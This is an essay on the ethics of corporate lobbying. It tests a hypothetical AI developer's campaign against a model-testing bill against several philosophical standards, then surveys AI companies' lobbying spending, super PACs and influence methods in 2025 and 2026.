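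Another defence of lobbying goes back to James Madison, a leading drafter of the US Constitution. He expected free people to split into factions, and he thought the best protection was to have so many that none could dominate. Later writers added that competing lobbyists inform legislators as well as checking one another. John F. Kennedy, whom Ostas quotes, called many lobbyists "expert technicians". He also pointed out that members of Congress represent places, so an industry or profession spread across many districts needs some other way to make its views known.

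Madison's defence is strongest when opposing interests check each other's claims. If a bill on AI testing sets developers against insurers, and consumer groups against both, each has a reason to find errors in the others' figures, and legislators can learn a lot from the dispute. The defence fails when one side doesn't lobby. Around 2015 the political scientist Lee Drutman estimated, in Good Authority's *What we get wrong about lobbying and corruption*, that American unions and groups representing consumers or taxpayers spent $1 on lobbying for every $34 that businesses spent. He had also asked 60 corporate lobbyists to name their leading opponent on a current issue, and none named a union or a public-interest group.

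These figures don't show who won, and businesses can sometimes check one another, as the insurers might check the developers. But *Does Corporate Lobbying Benefit Society?*, a 2022 overview, describes American business as fairly united against unions and proposals such as parental leave. Rivalry between companies helps the public least when the public wants something they all oppose.

Madison's defence also covers lobbying only insofar as it informs legislators. It gives a company a reason to explain its position, preferably where people who know the subject can test it, but not to outspend its opponents, because repeating an argument to a legislator who already understands it adds no information.

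Other defenders claim that self-interest serves the public in politics just as it does in markets. The business ethicists Hamilton and Hoch argued in 1997 that a responsible company is obliged to lobby, because lobbying promotes the interests of its employees, customers and suppliers as well as its shareholders. This defence is most convincing when a company complains about a cost that officials have overlooked, because the complaint reveals that cost a little as a rising price reveals a shortage.

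In a market, however, a company that wants something from people has to pay them for it. If it spends $5 million on lobbyists to win a $50 million subsidy, it pays the lobbyists but not the taxpayers who fund the subsidy. Adam Smith, who made the invisible hand famous, also complained at length about merchants who used their political influence to secure monopolies.

### Equal citizens and unequal budgets

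The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought of democracy as a partnership of equals, in which citizens deliberate together, the people rather than an elite are in charge, and everyone has an equal opportunity to take part. He used this ideal to interpret a 1990 Supreme Court decision that upheld Michigan's ban on corporations using their general funds to support or oppose candidates. The Court described the danger as corruption, though it did not mean bribery. Dworkin thought its real concern was that great concentrations of wealth make citizens unequal. The Court overruled the decision in *Citizens United* (2010), but Dworkin's moral argument doesn't depend on what the Constitution allows.

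The political philosopher John Rawls made a similar point about what he called the fair value of political liberties. Two citizens may have the same legal right to run for office, but the right is worth far more to the one who can afford a campaign. Rawls wanted everyone to have a fair opportunity to hold office and influence elections, whatever their wealth. Without that opportunity, the process is unfair in itself, and powerful groups can also take it over for their own ends.

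Dworkin and Rawls were mainly discussing elections, but their reasoning extends to lobbying because legislators have limited time, and a company that pays for twenty meetings gets more of it than a citizen who writes a letter. Feldman (2014), a Georgetown law professor, argues that lobbying contributes to injustice by making it harder to serve the whole population fairly. Mollona and Faldetta (2022), in *Ethics in corporate political action*, cite earlier research suggesting that companies' interests are more strongly represented than those of unions and charities, and propose justice as the standard for judging lobbying.

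By the standard of political equality, lobbying can be wrong even when it makes policy more efficient. A company that spends an enormous amount to pass an excellent law corrects a market failure, but it also denies other citizens an equal say. But equality gives little guidance about what to lobby for. A rich foundation that outspends industry to support a safety bill creates the same inequality, and most people would want to know whether the bill is any good before condemning the foundation. If only one company gives up its advantage, a less scrupulous rival may also gain it. Equality is therefore more useful to people writing lobbying laws than to a company deciding how to act under them.

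Miguel Alzola, a business ethicist, does apply it to companies. In *Corporate Dystopia* (2013), he argues that the wrong in corporate political activity has little to do with its consequences. He contends that American rules on lobbying and campaign finance are inconsistent with political equality and consent, and that companies that take advantage of them help to undermine democracy. Similarly, someone who votes twice wrongs the other voters even if the extra vote doesn't change the result. Alzola therefore doesn't have to prove that corporate money changed any result, which researchers have found difficult.

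But the man who votes twice breaks a rule that other people keep, whereas a company that lobbies acts legally and does what its opponents would do if they could afford it. Alzola must therefore also claim that taking advantage of unfair rules is wrong. That claim is convincing when the company lobbied to keep the rules unfair, but less convincing when a small firm hires one lobbyist to answer a false statement about its product.

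Robert Reich's conclusion is more sweeping. Like Friedman, he thinks a company's job is to make money and that the law should settle what else it owes society, but he would not let companies shape that law. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Taming the Corporation*, he wants the government to decide, for example, whether firms may contract with sweatshops or should retrain workers they no longer need, and he wants to stop firms from subverting those decisions by political means. In *No Obligations*, Reich calls it a sideshow to condemn companies for poor pay, because the harder task is to get corporate money out of politics so that citizens can decide the rules of the game. He adds in *Why Corporate Social Responsibility is BS* that the necessary legal changes won't happen while corporations keep spending vast sums on politics.

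Reich's proposal closes the gap in Friedman's theory, but it has drawbacks. The philosopher Thomas Christiano has observed that a society with a large business sector would be dangerously uninformed about itself if that sector had no voice. Silencing companies would also leave their wealthy owners free to lobby as private citizens. A milder version would require companies to stay quiet unless legislators invite them to testify. That would preserve much of the information, but only if legislators know which questions to ask, which is hard on a technical subject.

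### What could justify using the force of law?

In *Citizens as Contractualist Stakeholders*, David Silver (2012) doesn't want companies to withdraw from politics. He applies T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, a moral theory on which conduct is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. He looks for these principles by comparing what each person would lose under them, giving most weight to losses that affect people's ability to run their own lives.

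Silver thinks investors can't reasonably reject a principle that requires companies to restrain their lobbying, because citizens' interests outweigh theirs. Investors have an interest in controlling their property, including their shares. Citizens have an interest in being treated equitably by the political process and in sharing in decisions about how their society works. An investor may earn a little less if a company restrains its lobbying, but if it doesn't, officials may neglect people whose homes or health depend on the decision.

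Silver concludes that a company engaged in politics must take citizens' interests into account unless it has good reason to believe that other institutions reliably protect those interests. Friedman's division of labour depends on the assumption that they do, but Silver replies that companies cannot rely on this assumption while lobbying for whatever rules suit them.

Silver also argues that companies have a reason to distrust their own opinion of a regulation, because they experience its costs directly but are often badly placed to see its benefits. He thinks the power they get from money and managerial skill can be a problem for democracy even when their arguments are plausible, because that power doesn't depend on the merits of the arguments.

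He discusses oil companies that lobby over offshore drilling and safety equipment. The choice involves a trade-off between affordable energy and the risk of a spill, and the companies have expertise that few others have. They may take part in the debate, but they should not hire officials' friends and relatives to keep anyone else from getting a proper hearing. Their dealings with policymakers should also be open enough for voters to hold the policymakers accountable.

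The exception is the weak point in Silver's account, because a company has to judge for itself whether other institutions protect citizens well enough, and the bias he describes will affect that judgement too. An executive who thinks a rule is foolish will easily persuade himself that the legislature has heard enough from the rule's supporters.

Ostas derives a similar duty from the fact that a law, unlike a sale, is backed by force. He argues that anyone who wants to use force against other people needs a better reason than his own profit, so lobbyists and their clients both have a duty to seek "reasonably balanced and just laws".

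Many lobbyists disagree. Thomas Susman, a Washington lawyer whom Ostas quotes, doubts that he can identify the common good. A hydroelectric plant might provide cheap electricity for the poor but spoil a river, and Susman thinks choosing between them is Congress's job, not his. Ostas partly accepts this. In the American disputes over gas exploration in Alaska and embryonic stem cell research, every side had advocates who argued in public, so a lobbyist could argue for one side and leave Congress to weigh the competing interests.

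Ostas contrasts these disputes with an invented case in which morticians lobby over their own licensing requirements. The press isn't interested, nobody argues the other side, and the legislature's staff know little about the subject. The morticians could get the requirements set higher than public health demands, which would keep out new competitors and raise prices. Ostas thinks the morticians have to provide the balance themselves, since nobody else will. They can know that excluding rivals is not a public reason without having a complete theory of the common good.

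This standard is fairly practical, because a company can usually tell whether anyone is arguing against it. It is harder to apply when opponents exist but can barely afford to take part. The company can then call the process adversarial even though it faces little more resistance than the morticians did.

John Hasnas, a legal philosopher at Georgetown, starts from the same premise about force but reaches a quite different conclusion. In *Lobbying and Self-Defense* (2014), he argues that it is never justified to lobby for coercion merely to gain, at others' expense, what they would not trade voluntarily. He considers such lobbying morally equivalent to attacking the people who would lose. But because people may defend themselves and one another against attacks, he thinks defensive lobbying can be justified.

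Under Hasnas's standard, taxi owners who lobby to stop the city from issuing new licences are the attackers, and the drivers who want licences may hire lobbyists to defeat them. So two companies that use the same methods on the same bill may deserve different judgements. But lobbying to block a law is not always defensive. A factory that opposes a filter rule will say it is defending its property, while the people downstream will say that the waste was the attack and the rule is their defence. Nobody can use the standard to settle this dispute without first deciding whether the factory was entitled to discharge the waste.

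### Firms as the public's subcontractors

Amit Ron and Abraham Singer argue in *Everyone's Business* (2024) that the primary social responsibility of business is to democracy. In *The Social Subcontract* (2023), they compared commercial activity to subcontracting. A builder hired to add a room may choose his own tools and make a profit, because the householder gets a better room that way, but he may not use his access to the house to forge her signature on a larger contract. Similarly, the public lets firms pursue private interests for public reasons, and firms must not use that freedom to undermine the processes by which the public makes decisions.

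Singer explained the idea in a lecture in March 2026, which ECGI (2026), the European Corporate Governance Institute, summarised. A boxer may punch his opponent, but he may not bite him, punch the referee or bribe the ringside doctor. The market failures approach is mostly about biting, whereas Ron and Singer are more concerned with the referee. They give companies three duties:

- **Respect for democratic outcomes.** Companies should follow the spirit of democratic laws as well as the letter. Uber failed to do so when it expanded into cities that prohibited ride-sharing.
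- **Publicity.** Companies should expose decisions with significant public consequences to scrutiny.
- **Reflection.** Companies should consider how their conduct affects democracy, and may need to give particular people that job so that financial pressure doesn't crowd it out.

Publicity matters most for lobbying. Néron (2025), reviewing *Everyone's Business*, explains that Ron and Singer value lobbying that informs public deliberation but regard opaque lobbying as a form of corruption. Even if opaque lobbying doesn't distort the outcome, it excludes citizens "by the virtue of being left in the dark". Ron and Singer draw on the political theorist Mark Warren, who defined corruption in a democracy as duplicitous exclusion, or shutting people out of a decision while pretending to include them.

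Ron and Singer don't require companies to lobby for the public interest, because citizens disagree about what that is and need democratic politics to settle it. Ostas, by contrast, wants the morticians to work out a fair licensing rule. On Ron and Singer's view, a company that replaces the public's judgement with its own damages political equality even if it is trying to help.

Brian Berkey, a philosopher at the University of Pennsylvania, draws a more demanding conclusion from Ron and Singer's book. According to his review (Berkey 2025), they take the spirit of democratic procedures to be the equalisation of power among citizens. Agents with disproportionate power should therefore not use it to advance their own interests, at least when doing so would frustrate democratic values or the purposes for which the public gave them that power. Berkey finds this plausible and notes that its implications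 are quite radical. His main doubt is about deeply unjust laws, which he thinks firms would be justified in breaking more often than Ron and Singer seem to allow.

Ron and Singer value both publicity and equal power, but a company can meet the first standard while falling far short of the second. It can publish every memo and disclose every meeting and still overwhelm everyone who disagrees with it. Disclosure is enough if the wrong is secrecy, but if it is unequal power, the company also has to restrain its lobbying.

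Néron's objection is more practical. Ron and Singer rely on firms to recognise their democratic duties and police themselves, but a firm's incentives and governance may be designed to protect it from this kind of scrutiny. That is a good reason to require disclosure by law instead of relying on conscience. It doesn't show that firms lack these duties, since people can have duties they are unlikely to fulfil.

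TU Dresden's *New Publication in the Journal of Business Ethics* (2026) summarises a May 2026 article by Iwan Alijew and Benedikt Kapteina. They read Ron and Singer's theory as mainly one of restraint, concerned with what firms must not do to democracy. They argue that firms may also have positive obligations, under strict conditions, to help maintain the information and opportunities that citizens need to govern themselves. They call this "democratic groundwork", and their examples include educational programmes and partnerships with civil society organisations. They say that firms must not use such work to pursue political goals, and that it needs strict governance and oversight.

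This positive duty differs from Néron's own demand that companies support efficient laws, because a firm could fulfil it without taking a side on any bill. A developer might pay for a public explanation of how model testing works, written by people it cannot dismiss and whose work it cannot edit. This could be useful where a few companies hold most of the expertise. It is also an obvious way to buy influence, since the company paying may get to choose the writers. The strict conditions therefore matter more than the duty itself, and a company that can't meet them would do better to keep to restraint.

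### One campaign under twelve standards

Imagine a bill that would require outside testers to examine every large AI model before its release. A developer sincerely believes the bill is badly drafted, because the tests it names would delay releases for months without detecting the most dangerous abilities. Nobody outside the company has checked whether this is true. The developer spends $5 million to defeat the bill, while the bill's supporters have $500,000. The developer's lobbyists meet legislators in private and tell no lies, but the company never states its objections in public.

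| Standard | Verdict on the campaign | Fact that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of association | Permissible | The company's members may speak through it |
| Madison's rival interests | Doubtful | The critics cannot answer arguments they never hear |
| Self-interest, as in markets | Permissible | The bill would cost the company money |
| Market failures approach | Depends | Whether the bill would do more good than harm |
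| Political equality (Dworkin, Rawls) | Wrong | The company has ten times the money |
| Reich | Wrong | A company is lobbying at all |
| Silver | Wrong as conducted | Nothing ensures that citizens' interests get a fair hearing |
| Alzola | Wrong | The company exploits unfair rules on political influence |
| Ostas | Wrong unless it seeks a balanced law | The two sides do not meet in an open contest |
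| Hasnas | Depends | Whether the bill attacks the company or protects other people |
| Ron and Singer | Wrong as conducted | The public does not know what the company is arguing |
| Alijew and Kapteina | Wrong as conducted, and the company may owe more | Citizens lack the information to judge the bill |

The developer's sincerity does little to make its lobbying legitimate. Under Ostas's standard, a real defect in the bill is a proper reason to propose amendments, but believing in the defect doesn't justify a one-sided campaign that nobody can answer. Silver's point about bias also applies, because the developer knows exactly what a delay would cost it and has much less reason to find out whom the tests might protect.

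If the developer published its objections, supporting evidence and a list of its meetings early enough for critics to reply, Ron and Singer's complaint about secrecy would no longer apply. Critics could expose mistakes, which would strengthen Madison's defence and make the dispute begin to resemble the one over Alaska more than the one over morticians. Silver would probably judge the lobbying more favourably too, provided legislators listened to both sides. Reich would still want the developer to leave, and Dworkin's and Alzola's objections would remain because it would still have ten times the money.

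If the developer instead cuts its budget to $500,000 and keeps its meetings private, the objection to unequal spending largely disappears, but the public still can't see what the company is asking for. A small budget may be enough to block a bill if a key legislator hears only one side.

Suppose independent experts show that the tests would cost society $40 million a year and prevent only $10 million of harm. The market failures approach would then permit the developer to oppose the bill, and Hasnas's standard probably would too, because a costly rule that protects hardly anyone is hard to describe as a defence of the public. If the tests would prevent $200 million of harm, the market failures approach would condemn the developer's opposition even if the developer spent almost nothing and published every word. Neither finding would affect the complaint about secret meetings.

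Many of these verdicts are compatible, because the developer might be right about the bill and still wrong to fight it in private. The developer should first publish its objections, because this does little harm to a company whose objections are sound and lets other people check whether they are. The conflict over money is harder to resolve. If the bill is bad and an equal budget would not be enough to stop it, a developer that respects political equality has to let a harmful law pass. Reich and Alzola would accept that outcome for the sake of democratic control, while a supporter of the market failures approach would see it as an avoidable loss.

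## How do AI developers lobby, and do the methods matter?

A developer that wants to stop a testing bill can send lobbyists to see legislators, answer an agency's request for comments, suggest wording, pay for research, hire former officials, join a trade group or help elect people who oppose the bill. Officials need some of what these methods provide, especially technical knowledge, but each method can also mislead them.

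For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024 to find which methods matter most in regulatory capture. They define capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. Most of the experts were American, and none worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Experts named agenda-setting (influence over which problems and solutions officials consider) in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence through universities in 10, and control over information in 9. Experts in only four interviews thought donations and gifts were already important.

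These numbers are counts of informed opinions, not cases of influence, and most of the experts did not think American AI policy had been captured. They were more worried that companies would get weak rules, or none, than that large companies would use strict rules to shut out small ones. The ranking also predates a political fund for the AI industry, which investors and executives launched with more than $100 million about eighteen months after the interviews.

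### What the companies spend in Washington

Companies that lobby the US federal government have to report their spending every quarter. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, puts the combined lobbying spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia at about $7.5 million for July to September 2026. That was 61% more than in the same months of 2025, and it brought their total since the start of 2024 to about $37 million, roughly half of it spent in 2026.

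The three companies' own filings for the quarter add up to only $5.79 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the difference to Nvidia using a definition of lobbying from tax law, while the other two used the one in the lobbying statute. The table gives the companies' own figures. Meta's come from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), and earlier figures come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

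| Company | July to September 2026 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.9 million | $7.1 million in January to March 2026 |
| Nvidia | $2.15 million | Its first quarter above $2 million |
| Anthropic | $2.11 million | $1.6 million in January to March 2026, $360,000 a year before that |
| OpenAI | $1.53 million | $1 million in January to March 2026, $560,000 a year before that |

Older technology companies still spend far more than the specialist AI developers. According to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, Meta spent $26.29 million in 2025, more than any other company in any industry, while Amazon spent $17.89 million and Google's parent company Alphabet $13.10 million. But these sums cover every subject the companies lobby on. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026) reports that OpenAI's subjects in the latest filings included copyright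 as well as safety oversight and cybersecurity assessments of its most advanced models, while Anthropic's included child safety, chip exports and who pays for data centres' electricity.

Nobody can work out from such totals how much a company spent on a particular safety bill. Companies also name bills in the filings but don't have to state which side they took. A citizen can learn that OpenAI discussed safety oversight with the White House, but not whether the company asked for more or less oversight.

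### Private meetings and suggested wording

In a meeting, a developer can tell officials things they could not easily find out, such as how long a test takes or which abilities its next model may have. It can also choose what to leave out. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. They offered "a mix of genuinely helpful information" and points that suited the company. Because the former officials had real expertise, legislators would have needed expertise of their own to tell the two apart.

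The same staffer said companies like to argue over technical details, where they have most of the facts, and compared this to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics. If a bill's sponsor wants to know whether anyone should release a dangerous model, and the developer shifts the discussion to how one test is scored, the sponsor may lose an argument that has little to do with her question.

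Opponents can correct a misleading account only if they hear it. In 2023, 77% of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI were with industry, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. Private access may matter even more in Washington, where officials have made much of their AI policy case by case. In June 2026 the government used export controls to stop the release of Anthropic's Fable model over cybersecurity concerns. Policy analyst Gregory Allen complained that even written policy tends to take the form of letters to one company instead of rules for all (*Financial Times*, quoted in Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, 2026). Rivals and critics can respond to a proposed rule, but they may not see a letter until the company and the officials have agreed on it.

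Lobbyists also offer officials draft wording. This saves time for a small legislative staff and may make the law easier to comply with and enforce. But the wording can include an exemption that looks like a technical clarification. Experts in the interview study described companies trying to weaken the European Union's AI Act by widening its definition of open-source models, which would have exempted more developers. A legislator who receives such a definition should know who wrote it and which companies it would exempt. If the developer discloses both, suggesting the wording is no worse than giving evidence.

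### Comments that anyone can read

American agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments from anyone and consider them before issuing the final version. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) used these comments to test the fear that companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from ten agencies. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared commenters, adjusting for comment length.

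Businesses cited fewer sources than every other group except individuals. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often. Businesses were not unusual in citing their own work, but 64% of the in-house research they cited had not been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that companies can capture regulators through the information in public comments alone. They also point out that citing so little evidence conflicts with the companies' calls for evidence-based policy.

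That criticism is fair when a company makes a claim about research without citing any. But the number of citations doesn't measure how useful a comment is. A developer can accurately state, without citing anything, that a required test would take its engineers six weeks, and a university can cite twenty papers that have little to do with the rule. A company that can explain itself in private also has less need to do so in writing, so a short list of sources may only mean that it made its case elsewhere.

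Research on other industries is mixed on whether comments change rules. Tran and colleagues describe studies in which well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had a disproportionate effect on final rules. They also describe a study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Its author, Love, thinks agencies discuss comments they reject partly to protect themselves in court. An agency may therefore mention a company throughout its explanation of a rule but change very little at the company's request.

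Whatever their effect, public comments have an ethical advantage over private meetings because critics can read them. If a developer tells an agency in a public comment that a test is useless, the test's inventor can see the claim and reply.

### Trade groups and the appearance of agreement

Trade associations let officials learn how a rule would affect an industry without consulting every company in it, and they let small firms share the cost of a lawyer. But an association may represent its members badly. Experts told Wei and colleagues that larger companies may have more control over an association's decisions, and a congressional staffer said that associations generally opposed any regulation of general-purpose AI. A researcher at a technical organisation called the perception of industry consensus "by far the biggest channel of influence", because governments tend to defer to it.

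The comments study suggests that companies and their trade associations divide the work of lobbying. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, and government documents at more than twice the rate. A company can thus submit a friendly, informal comment in its own name while its association makes the legal case against the rule.

There is nothing wrong with lobbying through a trade association if the company agrees with the association's position and says so. But a developer that praises a safety bill in public while its membership fees help to defeat it misleads officials about what it wants. It has to tell legislators that the association doesn't speak for it on that bill. It doesn't have to resign over every disagreement, since an association that lobbies on forty bills will sometimes take positions that each member opposes.

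### Paying for research and defining safety

Academic research on large models needs more computing power than most universities can afford. When a developer provides money or access, officials may get studies that would not otherwise exist. But the funding can mislead officials even if every researcher is honest. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that industry can support "people who genuinely have ideological commitments that happen to line up with theirs". Suppose three of the ten researchers who study a safety test think it works badly. If a developer funds only those three, legislators will hear their view from three well-equipped laboratories and may never hear from the other seven researchers.

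Critics often compare these practices with those of older industries. Tran and colleagues summarise researchers' arguments that AI firms, like tobacco and fossil fuel companies before them, fund academics, sponsor academic events and control the resources that researchers need. In *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter limits on money in politics, extends the comparison to the lobbying and election spending of oil, drug and cryptocurrency companies.

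AI developers and tobacco companies use similar lobbying methods, but that doesn't show that they have done the same wrong. Tobacco companies knew that smoking caused cancer and paid for research to make the public doubt it. To accuse an AI developer of the same thing, a critic needs evidence that it concealed or denied a danger it knew about. A grant to a university is not such evidence, and some developers talk about catastrophic risks more than their critics would like. Critics have a stronger complaint when a developer withholds facts that officials need. One expert in the interview study noted that OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, while other developers still released such details. A developer may have good commercial or security reasons to keep information from the public. It has much weaker reasons to keep that information from a regulator who can protect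 it, and none to make claims to the regulator that it knows the information contradicts.

A developer can also mislead officials about what would make its models safe. Yew and Judge, whose work Tran and colleagues cite, argue that technical claims about AI safety can redirect oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI firms. A developer might design a set of tests, publish its good results and tell legislators that a law would duplicate what it already does. Officials then discuss whether the developer follows its own policy instead of whether someone else should have written it. Some of the experts interviewed in 2024 had this worry about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company intends to adopt as its models become more capable, and about the voluntary commitments developers made to the White House in 2023.

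The argument shows that safety work can serve a lobbying purpose, not that it usually does. Wei and colleagues add that self-regulation can often be beneficial. A legislature can also build on a voluntary test that works. But a developer can't honestly offer the test as a substitute for a legal duty without mentioning that it is free to drop the test at any time.

### Former officials and borrowed staff

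People who have worked in government know how a bill becomes law and whom to call about it. Companies that hire them get better advice, and officials get lobbyists who understand their problems. But an official who hopes for such a job may avoid offending a future employer. An expert at an American think tank expected that industry would be eager to hire whoever wrote the first AI rules.

Two experts independently mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official known as a critic of the technology industry. He later co-founded the French AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. Other officials might have trouble judging his advice, since he could speak with a regulator's authority about a rule that would cost his own company money. This doesn't prove that he was insincere in either job.

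Staff can also move in the other direction, because companies sometimes help pay for technical positions in government. A former congressional staffer said this expertise sometimes makes legislators less likely to adopt the most extreme regulation. These staff may recognise bad rules before they pass, or they may share the assumptions of the industry they came from. An office that depends on industry for all its technical staff can't easily tell which. The experts disagreed in 2024 about how much any of this mattered, and some thought it would become serious only after governments had rules to enforce.

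### Money in elections

Election spending affects who holds office and what officials fear, but it gives them no information about a rule. In the United States, it is done mainly through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

The largest super PAC on the industry's side is Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 and copied the methods of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. It supports Democrats through an affiliate called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission. It also has a non-profit arm, Build American AI, that can run issue advertisements without disclosing its donors (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*). The network wants a national framework for AI instead of separate state laws. This would require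 pre-emption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject.

Two former members of Congress founded Public First, a rival network that supports stricter rules and opposes pre-emption. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reported that the network's committee Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Meta set up two super PACs of its own. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reported that one of them, the American Technology Excellence Project, pledged "tens of millions" for state candidates who favour the industry.

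The table combines donations reported in Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) with the November 2026 congressional results in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, $50 million; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million | Anthropic, at least $40 million |
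| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's record looks much better, but it backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won without it. An Intercept analysis, summarised by HR NEWS, found that both networks concentrated on primaries and put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. When Leading the Future took larger risks, it often lost. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* describes the defeat of Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, after American Mission and another pro-industry committee supported her.

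The best-known contest was a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Alex Bores had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, a bill to make AI developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. He lost, although Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. Because the side that spent less won, the result is poor evidence that money decided the race. But legislators elsewhere may have noticed that sponsoring an AI safety law can bring an $8 million campaign against them. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the large technology companies, accused Leading the Future of trying to "intimidate" lawmakers into avoiding the subject.

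Voters may not know that such a campaign is about AI. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) describes an American Mission advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate in Texas. It called him a Trump conservative and mentioned "promoting American technology investment", but it did not refer to AI directly. The network had chosen him for his position on AI but gave voters other reasons to support him. This is common in political advertising, and the statements may all be true, but voters cannot weigh a candidate's position on AI law if nobody tells them it is at stake.

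### Greg Brockman's $25 million

OpenAI's executives have become more public in calling for federal safety rules. In September 2026 Brockman signed the White House's voluntary safety agreement for the company, promising internal controls and independent auditors. Yet he and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, which opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Critics took this as evidence that OpenAI supports safety rules in public while funding opposition to them. OpenAI replied in a blog post that the Brockmans gave the money in a personal capacity.

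That reply is correct about who made the donation. A person doesn't lose his political rights by becoming president of a company, and an employer held responsible for every employee's donations would soon want to control them. But the reply is less convincing when the donor is one of the company's top executives, the donation concerns laws that would bind the company, and he signs agreements on the same subject on its behalf. A legislator who hears OpenAI ask for regulation and knows what happened to Bores may reasonably wonder which to take more seriously.

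The two positions may also be less contradictory than they look. Leading the Future says it wants a national framework, and OpenAI says it wants federal rules. Brockman wrote in 2025 that "being pro-AI does not mean being anti-regulation". Someone could sincerely want one demanding federal law and oppose fifty different state laws. But "a national framework" could mean compulsory testing by outsiders or almost nothing, and a group can campaign for one without saying which it wants. OpenAI could clarify its own position by stating which duties it wants in a federal law, and whether it would still support pre-emption if Congress left them out.

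According to NDTV Profit, Brockman later backed out of giving the group another $25 million, amid strong objections from OpenAI employees after the Bores race. The employees evidently did not see his donations as purely private.

Anthropic gave its money to Public First Action as a company, so the donation was clearly company policy. That makes it easier to judge, but not necessarily better. A citizen who believes in political equality can object to Anthropic's $40 million and Brockman's $25 million for the same reason. Opponents also accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would hamper its rivals.

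The wider gap between public and private positions is harder to document because what companies tell legislators in private is rarely published. Wei and colleagues cite press reports that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. A company may change its mind, or support a bill's aim but dislike its text. But a company that tells the public it wants a law and tells legislators it doesn't is lying to one of them.

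### Would regulation lose a race with China?

Companies regularly tell policymakers that the United States must avoid regulating general-purpose AI to win an arms race with China, according to the 2024 interviews. Leading the Future used this argument against the RAISE Act, which it said would "open the door for China to win the global race for AI leadership". This is at least the right kind of reason, because if leading in AI would make Americans in general safer or richer, a rule that gives up the lead would harm the public as well as the developer. The argument resembles that of the paint factory whose customers would switch to an unregulated producer.

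The argument that regulation would shrink American developers' lead succeeds against a particular rule only if the rule would slow them enough to matter, and losing that much of the lead would be worse than the harm the rule would prevent. Advocates often assert both points without estimating either. Suppose American developers are 26 weeks ahead, and a testing law delays each release by two weeks. If they can train the next model while the last one is being tested, every release comes two weeks later, and the lead falls to 24 weeks and stays there. If they have to wait for each model to pass before training the next, the delays add up, and five releases would reduce the lead by ten weeks. A developer can say which case is closer to how its own work is organised.

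Most of the duties in the RAISE Act, such as publishing a safety plan and reporting serious incidents, take staff time but seem unlikely to delay a model by months. The bill also prohibited the release of high-risk models. The race argument has more force against that rule, but the case for the rule is also stronger, because a model that helps attackers break into American computer systems does not obviously give the United States an advantage. The government accepted a delay for such reasons when it stopped the release of Fable.

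Someone who argues that a few weeks' delay would hand China the lead can hardly support selling China the most advanced chips, which might help Chinese developers much more than the delay would. They also cannot assume that the public shares their priorities. A September 2025 Gallup poll, which Gold also cites, found that 80% of American adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. Most people may be wrong about the danger, but a company that wants to overrule them owes them a fuller explanation than that the US is in a race with China.

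### What the spending has achieved

Companies tend to lobby hardest when a rule threatens them, so higher spending can indicate weakness as well as strength. The AI industry has lost some of its largest fights. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute and a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, said in July 2026 that the industry had "lost resoundingly" when it tried to persuade Congress to block state AI laws. But she thought it had still had a good quarter because very little other regulation had changed, and she credited lobbying for the government's preference for mild signals over enforceable rules.

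She may be right, but Congress passes few laws on most subjects. To show that lobbying prevented an AI law, one would have to show that the law would otherwise have passed. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* noted that New York's governor was considering a weaker version of the RAISE Act shortly after the advertisements against Bores began. The timing could mean that the campaign frightened the governor, but it fits equally well with objections she already had or with ordinary bargaining over a bill.

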